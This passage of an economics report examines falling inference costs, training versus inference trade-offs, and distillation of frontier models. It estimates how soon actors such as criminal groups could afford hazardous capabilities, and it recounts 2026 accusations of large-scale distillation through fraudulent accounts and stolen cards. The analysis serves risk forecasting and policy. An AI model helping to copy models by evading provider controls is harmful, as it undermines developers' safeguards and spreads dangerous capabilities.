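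Zhu's rate describes the prices that buyers in general face. Attackers who want a particular ability will look for the cheapest model that has it, so studies that track the cheapest model are a better guide to what they would pay, as long as the seller is willing to sell to them.

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski and colleagues | Tokens, cheapest model at a fixed score, 2021–2025 | 40× for GPT-4's GPQA score | 9× to 900× across scores |
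| *The Price of Progress* | Whole test, 2024–2025 | 5× to 10× | 2× to 26× (90% intervals, GPQA and AIME) |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score, 2023–2026 | 13× | 4.7× to 75×, by age of the level |
| Zhu | Tokens, whole market, 2025–2026 | 1.7× | 1.1× to 2.4× (95% interval) |

### Long tasks

An attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks takes many steps and can use 100 million tokens, whereas a GPQA question needs only one answer. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of these benchmarks to that kind of work, because the model has to read unfamiliar code and repair it in several steps, but it also provides the weakest evidence. *The Price of Progress* has only 13 data points for its main estimate on this benchmark, and the 90 percent interval runs from a 32× fall each year to a rise of almost 50 percent. The paper also uses current prices for cached tokens (text that the model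 has already processed) because it had no historical ones, and these tokens make up much of the cost of the test.

Two other coding benchmarks give much faster rates. In WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, a model writes code, sees how well it worked and tries again, up to five times. Matching the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task with that model and 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B, released a year and a half later. Across all score levels, the cost halved about every two months, a fall of roughly 65× a year. Other ways of fitting the line give halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months, or falls of 146× to 33× a year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the halving time was between 1.0 and 2.4 months. The tasks in both benchmarks are short, and the calculation applies mid-2025 prices to older models, though open models may have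 been more expensive to run when they were released.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software firm CatalystNeuro, reports that reaching a given level on Artificial Analysis's index cost about a thirtieth as much per task as it had a year earlier. The index now gives more weight to agentic work. Zhu could not establish any decline in cost per completed task, but that result relies on token counts measured once, in the summer of 2026, and covers only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest for their ability. Zhu's result neither confirms nor refutes the faster estimates.

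None of these studies priced hazardous tasks, so applying their rates to such work is a guess, and the result depends heavily on which rate is used. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Two years later the same job would cost about $360 at Zhu's rate, $40 at 5× a year, and $6 at 13× a year. About 10× a year seems a reasonable middle guess for long tasks, with a range at least as wide as 3× to 50×.

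### Where the savings come from

Gundlach's team separates the fall in prices into the parts due to thinner profit margins, better chips, and better models and software. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps hosts from charging much more than their computing costs, and the price of running these models should follow the cost of running them. That price fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. Dividing the fall for all models by these figures gives an estimate of how much came from thinner margins. Dividing the open-weight figures by the improvement in chips then leaves the part that came from better models and software.

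| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Better chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better models and software | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All three, multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The chip figure is probably a little high. The team assumed that the cost of the same performance falls 30 percent a year, based on an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises 30 percent a year, but that rise lowers the cost by only about 23 percent. Using 1.3× for chips raises the factor left for models and software to 3.5× or 3.6×. Margins are the least dependable source of future savings, because they can shrink only until the price reaches the cost.

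Most of the saving comes from making models smaller, which reduces the computing needed for each token. In November 2021 GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, cost $60 per million tokens. By September 2024 Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion parameters, cost $0.08 and did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The newer model is 58 times smaller and 750 times cheaper, so chips, software and competition together account for the remaining factor of about 13. The smaller model may have needed more training than a large one with the same score.

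Developers can also design a large model to use only some of its parameters for each token, which is called a mixture of experts. *The Price of Progress* found many mixture-of-experts models among the open-weight models that offered the best score for their cost at moderate and high prices, but ordinary designs were still cheapest at low scores.

Serving software determines how efficiently a chip handles requests. According to *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), new chips bring a jump in performance about once a year, while software such as vLLM and SGLang improves continuously. Caching is especially useful for agents, which resend their whole history at every step, because a server that has stored its earlier calculations can skip most of the work. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, more than 95 percent of the input comes from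 the cache. Cached tokens cost roughly a tenth as much as ordinary ones, so the input to such a session costs about 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 of the full price, or about a seventh.

Chips have also improved in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and large models are spread over several chips that must exchange data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) therefore introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined this index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in the year to late 2026, while its raw compute grew 2.6×. The chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work per unit of raw compute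 as a year before. If the price of raw compute keeps falling by 1.3× a year, a gain that size would cut the hardware cost of agentic work by about 2.3× in a year. Some of what Gundlach's team attributes to models and software may have come from faster memory instead.

### List prices and real costs

Nearly all these studies use list prices, which can differ from both what customers pay and what the work costs the provider. Zhu notes that large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts, and that providers charge less for cached text and for work that can wait. One model in Zhu's data had three prices on its release day, depending on where a customer bought it. If discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than list prices.

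A provider can also sell below cost. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that some of the fall in prices comes from subsidies, because investors' money lets AI companies make large losses. An actor who depends on a subsidised service would lose the benefit if the company raised its prices. Gundlach's team left out models with a price of zero because it took them to be promotional offers. It also saw the price of some old models rise when the cheapest hosts stopped offering them.

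For someone who hosts an open-weight model, the cost of hardware matters more than list prices. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Even if the building and its chips lasted ten years, they would cost about four times as much per year as operations. Commercial hosts spread that expense over many customers by keeping their chips busy day and night. A person with one machine at home usually can't, so they pay more per task than the hosts' prices suggest.

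### The price of the best score

The cost of getting the best available result has risen even though tokens have become cheaper, because the best models use far more of them. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of matching the record score on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and AIME grew 3× to 18× a year. If the price of inference falls 10× but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at a high setting. *The Price of Progress* warns that the best abilities could end up mainly with users who have large budgets.

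The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a capability that depends on a lot of inference stays expensive, because users pay for the inference every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls so quickly. Suppose a user can just afford the record score one year, and the next year's record costs 3 to 18 times as much. If the price of reaching a given score falls 13× a year, the new record takes between five and fourteen months to come within the user's budget.

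How much this delay matters depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress among the best-value models disappears when cost is held constant. On the mathematics and coding tests, scores rose about as fast with a capped budget as without one. In an AIME example from Gundlach's team, models costing 10 cents took about three months to match the performance that had cost a dollar. Cyberattacks are closer to coding than to science questions, so a small budget may be less of a handicap there.

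### Scarce chips in 2026

Cheaper inference depends partly on the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), and the total stock roughly tripled in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). But Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in the spring of 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply, and memory was scarce as well.

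Agents are one reason for the shortage of computing power. Long sessions with many steps now make up most of the traffic that providers serve, according to Quilici and colleagues. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them, so a falling price does not by itself relieve the shortage.

Zhu's index stopped falling at about the same time. It showed no decline from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall of about 17 percent. Scarcity may be the cause, but a lack of cheap new models may also explain it, since past declines came in months when such models appeared. The lowest price for reaching an older level of performance kept falling. GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out during the shortage, matched o3's science score at a tiny fraction of the price.

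A shortage raises costs for some actors more than others. Someone who rents a model pays more if providers raise their prices, and someone who wants to host one pays more for the machine. Someone who already owns a machine and has downloaded the weights pays for little except electricity, and can switch to a better small model whenever a developer releases one.

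## How training and inference spending substitute for each other

A small model that is cheap to run can cost more to train than a larger model of the same ability. A developer can also spend less on training and have the model write out more reasoning each time someone uses it. Forecasters therefore can't predict the cost of a dangerous capability from separate charts of training and inference costs, because a fall in one may have caused a rise in the other.

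### Training longer to run cheaply

Both costs depend on a model's size. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the standard approximations. Passing one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many, so each training token costs 6N. With D training tokens:

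training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute per token ≈ 2 × N

The amount of training text affects only the cost of training. A developer who makes a model smaller and trains it on more text pays more for training but less for every token at inference.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B (2023) on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B (2024) on 15 trillion. Training compute rose about tenfold, according to the data in Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*, but the model stayed the same size, so generating a token took about as much compute as before. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that until March 2023 developers mostly chose the model size that needed the least training compute for a given ability. Smaller models trained for longer became the better choice once inference took up a large part of developers' spending.

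DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a given training budget produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter, and this ratio is the usual benchmark. Llama 2 70B was trained on 29 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B on 214. An August 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1× a year since 2022 and that recent models are at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of the growth comes from mixture-of-experts designs, in which only some parameters are active, meaning used, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall. Its design keeps the computing per token low, but hosting it still requires enough memory for the whole model.

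Suppose a developer halves a model's size and has to train it on four times as much text to keep its ability. Training now takes 6 × (N ÷ 2) × 4D = 12ND operations, twice as many as before, but each generated token takes N operations instead of 2N. The savings make up for the extra 6ND training operations after 6D generated tokens. For Chinchilla, which learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, that would be 8.4 trillion, as many as 84,000 attempts on one of AISI's simulated networks would use. A company with millions of customers easily generates that many. A criminal group training a model for its own use probably would not, but if a developer publishes the weights, the group can run the smaller model without doing the extra training.

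*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that models are shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size the Chinchilla study recommends. This can't continue indefinitely, because models that are too small stop working well. One estimate the paper cites puts the smallest workable model at about 30 percent of the recommended size, and another study found that models below a critical size never learn rare and complex tasks, however much data they get. If the skills needed for a serious cyberattack are rare in training data, cheap small models may fall short on those skills first.

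### Thinking longer to train cheaply

Reasoning models shift costs from training to inference. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much training compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate uses a curve fitted to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, it was about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. A similar comparison of Claude models gave gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to training compute.

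Saving money on training raises the cost of running the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking mode multiplies the output by another 10 to 20.

Ho and Berg attributed about half of Claude 3.7's gain over its predecessor to extra training and half to longer reasoning. Ord argues in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025) that this gives training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 writes more than the earlier model even with extended thinking off. Ord compared the models at an equal number of tokens and counted only the remaining difference as a gain from training.

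| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Longer reasoning cost up to 30 times as much per question. This evidence comes from one pair of models on three tests with checkable answers, and it relies on the assumption that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of 3.5. Reasoning also helps some kinds of work far more than others, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed almost no improvement.

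Ruiloba Portilla's data cover many more models and give a rough rate at which inference substitutes for training. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25×, but the token counts work out at about 1.2 orders.) The cost of running the models rises by less than that, because smaller models are cheaper per token. If both groups had the same ratio of data to parameters, the models with a tenth of the training compute would be about 3.2 times smaller, and running them would cost about 4.5 times as much. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written before reasoning models existed, suggested a worse rate of 10 to 100 times more inference for each tenfold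 saving on training.

In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores also levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any token budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, although the smaller one gained more on an easier test. A group with a weak model may be unable to do a hard task by spending more on inference. Where longer reasoning does help, it can make a model much more capable than its training compute suggests, which is Ord's main objection to compute thresholds.

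### Inference at deployment and during training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes two uses of the extra inference. Inference at deployment is the computing a model uses to answer a request, and whoever runs the model pays for it every time. Inference during training is the computing a developer uses to generate further training material with a model, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program can check. The developer pays for that once, and the improved model may then need less reasoning to give equally good answers.

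Ord uses DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example of how heavy use of inference in training can produce a model that needs little inference to play well. DeepMind started with an untrained network. Copies of it played 25,000 games against each other, using a search procedure that ran the network thousands of times before choosing each move. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of the best human players.

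In October 2025 Ord knew of no company that had made the full cycle work for language models, though developers had reportedly tried parts of it. OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3, and xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as on pre-training for Grok 4. Whether developers use inference in training or leave it to deployment affects who can use the resulting ability. A criminal who downloads a model that needs heavy inference at deployment has to pay for that inference, but gets the benefit free with the weights if the developer has already used the inference in training.

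### How long high running costs protect open weights

Ord applied the deployment case to open and stolen weights. Suppose training compute stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference behind the best results grows a hundredfold. A thief saves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls every year, but still has to pay for all the inference. In February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord concluded that open weights would then be worth much less to the people who download them and would do less to spread dangerous capabilities. By October Ord expected the risks to fall only "somewhat", and had added an exception for people who need a few tasks done very well, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. They can afford a lot of inference on each task, which may make more models good enough.

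The exception follows from the formula A + n × R. Publishing the weights cuts A, the cost of acquiring the model, to almost nothing, but Ord argues that R, the cost of each task, stays high. A high R would be a serious obstacle for a gang that wants to attack thousands of companies, but would matter little to a terrorist group with a dozen questions.

Even the gang could eventually afford the task if its price keeps falling. If a task costs k times what an actor can pay and its price falls by a factor of r each year, the actor can afford it after log k ÷ log r years. The table uses values of r from 3 to 50 for long tasks, with 10 as the middle guess.

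| Cost relative to what the actor can pay | Price falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 7 months |
| 30 times | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

Ord's hundredfold increase would therefore give a lead of about two years at the middle rate. Epoch AI made the same point in reply to Ord, using the example of a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and $500 two years later. Epoch AI also compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve 27 percent of them, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about 3×, or about 5× a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would last almost three years. The decline could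 slow, because very small models may never be good general agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

These waiting times apply to a capability. A particular stolen or downloaded model may stay expensive to run for much longer, because most of the fall in price comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones. If the model stayed the same and only hardware improved, at 1.3× a year, a hundredfold gap would take more than 17 years to close, though better serving software would shorten that. Actors banned by closed providers also need someone to publish a newer open-weight model. *The Price of Progress* found that prices for open-weight models fell about 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond, which implies a wait of about three years for the same gap.

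Governments could use the delay to prepare, but only if someone pays to find out what models can do while those abilities are still expensive to use. Thorough testing already costs millions of dollars a year, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. A tester with a small budget could miss an ability that becomes cheap a year later.

Running costs may also be less of a barrier than Ord assumes. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs were rising at the frontier. Woodruff (2026), in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, used data from the testing organisation METR, which measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. When models succeeded at tasks of about that length, they cost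 roughly 3 percent of what a human would, and this share did not rise as models improved. When Woodruff capped spending at a thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models could handle still doubled about every three months.

Woodruff and Ord disagree mainly about how to calculate an hourly cost. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its time horizon by the length of that horizon. But the budget has to cover some tasks much longer than the horizon, which inflates the result. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. Woodruff's figures are probably too low, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks and failed attempts also cost money. Woodruff's figures are still the better guide to who can afford an attack, since an attacker can set a spending limit and give up on targets that exceed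 it.

### Reading the two charts together

At a given level of ability, the cheapest model to train is often not the cheapest to run. Suppose that model X costs $1 million to train and $10 a task to run, while model Y has the same ability but costs $10 million to train and $1 a task to run. X sets the record for training cost and Y sets the record for inference cost. A forecaster who combines the two records would wrongly assume that a single model exists that costs $1 million to train and $1 a task to run.

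| | 100,000 tasks | 1 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both records combined | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| Model X | $2 million | $11 million |
| Model Y | $10.1 million | $11 million |

The actual cost at a million tasks is more than five times the forecast. An actor who trains a model for a few tasks would choose X, but one who can download either would choose Y.

Forecasters can also count one improvement twice. A method that halves the parameters a model needs, with the same training data, halves both 6ND and 2N and so appears on both charts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates of efficiency gains, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8-month figure is for training compute and the 7½-month figure is for the price of running a model, so their closeness does not confirm either one. Multiplying two such rates would be a worse mistake,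 because if A and R both fall 3×, the total A + n × R also falls 3×, not 9×.

One way to correct for inference spending is to compare training costs at a fixed token budget. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort and omits the cost of inference, as Scher acknowledges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without, from the same training run. Some of the gain that the method attributes to cheaper training therefore comes from spending more on inference.

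Comparisons between models of different sizes work better when spending is held fixed, because a larger model's tokens cost more. Gundlach and colleagues' measured rates for the best-value models imply that a score of 50 percent on GPQA Diamond would rise in a year to about 79 percent if spending could grow, but only to 66 percent at constant cost.

It is safest to report both training and inference costs for each model. Reported this way, Scher's two Qwen models show a trade-off, since the newer one took an eleventh of the training compute but cost 11 times as much to test. A forecaster can then price the training compute, assume a number of tasks an actor would attempt and compare the models' total costs. This comparison still omits any compute a stronger model used to generate a weaker model's training data, which is counted in neither the weaker model's training compute nor its users'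 bills.

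## Copying a stronger model through its outputs

A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers avoids much of the development cost, because somebody else paid to develop the stronger model. This is loosely called distillation. The copier sends many questions and tasks to the stronger model, or teacher, and saves the answers with as much of the teacher's written reasoning as it can get. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, just as pre-training teaches a model to predict ordinary text. The student normally starts as a complete model with plenty of general knowledge, so the new text mostly changes how it uses that knowledge.

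In the method that gave distillation its name, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough for this. Outsiders have only the teacher's answers to work from. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts, write practice tasks or clean up existing data. Lambert thinks most distillation is this kind of data processing.

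### The bill for a copy

Distillation turns the running cost of one model into the acquisition cost of another. If the student starts from a free open-weight model, a copy costs roughly

(answer tokens × price per token) + compute to train the student on them

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how much data distillation can involve. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, to distill its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000 and 100 billion would cost $1 million.

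The second term is small. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. That is about 850 chip-hours, or $1,700, at the chip speed, utilisation and price from the worked example at the start of this report. On the same assumptions, the 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-72B would cost about $19 million. Someone who starts from a downloaded Qwen model avoids that cost.

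DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. In a September advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call the figure misleading because it omits the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. But even 100 billion tokens of that data, at list prices, would raise the total to only $6.6 million. DeepSeek's spending on its own experiments and American companies' earlier spending on developing the teacher models are larger omissions.

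Real bills may be much higher or lower than these. The best models often cost more than $10 per million tokens, and the copier also pays for the questions it sends. But the advisory describes companies saving money by sharing premium subscriptions among many developers, and Anthropic has found copiers using stolen payment cards.

The price per token in the formula falls just as it does for other customers. If renting a given level of ability gets 10 times cheaper each year, the middle estimate for long tasks, then answers that cost $40,000 one year cost $4,000 the next. Cheaper inference therefore makes training cheaper too, at least for a company that is satisfied with copying last year's best model.

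### How much compute a copy saves

DeepSeek's student models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in several sizes, and the smaller ones scored lower. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
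| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 97 percent of R1's score on MATH, an easier set of competition problems than AIME, and 87 percent of its score on GPQA. It needs about a twentieth of R1's memory, so it is much easier to host. The smallest student did well on MATH but solved barely a third as many AIME problems as R1. On GPQA, where guessing among four options earns 25 percent, it scored 33.8 percent.

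Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for the GPQA scores several-fold, and for the MATH scores by multiple orders of magnitude. This difference suggests that the savings depend heavily on which ability is being copied. The essay therefore also looks for savings among models that keep about 95 percent of their performance across many subjects, where the evidence is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

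OpenAI's "mini" models are the other example. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. OpenAI had full access to the original models, which an outside copier lacks. Neither example directly measures savings in training compute, since the savings were in data for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a copier can save several-fold on broad abilities and much more on narrow ones.

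The essay's larger question is whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) combined. Smaller companies can invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and probably better-paid researchers. Smaller companies can also imitate published or rumoured ideas. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with perhaps half the compute. But ideas flow in both directions, so imitation doesn't favour the smaller company much. Distillation favours it more, because the weaker company gains more from the stronger one's answers. Epoch AI still doubts that distillation makes up for having a tenth of the compute.

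### The 2026 accusations

The dispute over copying became public in detail on February 23, 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's requests focused on reasoning and grading answers, while Moonshot's and MiniMax's focused on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it had detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for these attributions. TechInformed reported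 that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it published.

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter and probably came from a small team. He estimated that the other two companies had collected perhaps 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly by MiniMax, which was enough to "meaningfully improve" post-training. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for the part of training that could use such data.

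In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

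In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with answers from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) also reports that outside experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China said its AI industry had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

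Xian's argument rules out pre-training K3 on Fable's answers, but a final round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) is much quicker. At 10,000 tokens an exchange, 4 billion tokens is 400,000 exchanges. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take about 2,700 chip-hours, or roughly three hours on 1,000 chips. Moonshot could have done this in two weeks, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

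The September advisory repeated the accusation about K3 and added that the Chinese government probably knew what the six companies were doing. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It says that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 came out that January, so it could not have been trained on their outputs, though later versions of V3 could have been.

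Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, accuses seven companies and gives much larger counts than the February statement.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
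| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

At 10,000 tokens an exchange, Alibaba's total would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, roughly a twelfth of the text on which it pre-trained Qwen2.5-72B. Those tokens would cost $15 million at the price assumed above. Lambert wrote in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training. Counts this large weaken that judgement, but they don't prove the agencies' stronger claim. A copier may discard most of what it collects, and DeepSeek's students improved greatly with only 4 billion tokens.

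OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By then, China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). By mid-October, the US government had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any company on its trade blacklist for it (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

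### What copying cannot supply

A student model loses ability as it gets smaller, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills. Mini models do especially badly on tests that depend on recalling facts, probably because a smaller model has less room to store them. This limits how far distillation can cut running costs, since a model small enough for a laptop may lack the specialist knowledge a hard task needs.

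Such losses may not show up in benchmark scores when the training questions resemble the popular tests. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. Researchers have also often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with copying, because the attempts it rewards have to come from the model in training, and generating them takes most of the compute. A developer copying a stronger model can buy tasks and grading from it but must still run its own model at scale. Anthropic defends export controls on chips with a related argument, that large-scale copying needs advanced chips. That holds for a company that wants to match the frontier, but a group that only wants to train a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens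 needs under a thousand chip-hours, which it can rent for less than the price of a used car.

The teacher's owner can also refuse to sell access. According to Anthropic, every campaign it had found since February targeted models on general sale, and it had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. A smaller step is to hide some or all of a model's reasoning. Google began to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably because it feared distillation, and Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

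A company that keeps a model private gives up the income from selling it, and Lambert doubts that any leading company would stop selling access to its models through an API, the interface that lets customers' software send requests. Copiers may also benefit indirectly from a private model. Leading companies use internal models to write training data for the models they sell, so some of a private model's ability can reach the public model and anyone who copies it. A model trained on another model's outputs sometimes overtakes it, too. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from versions of Opus.

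### Whether hazardous abilities carry over

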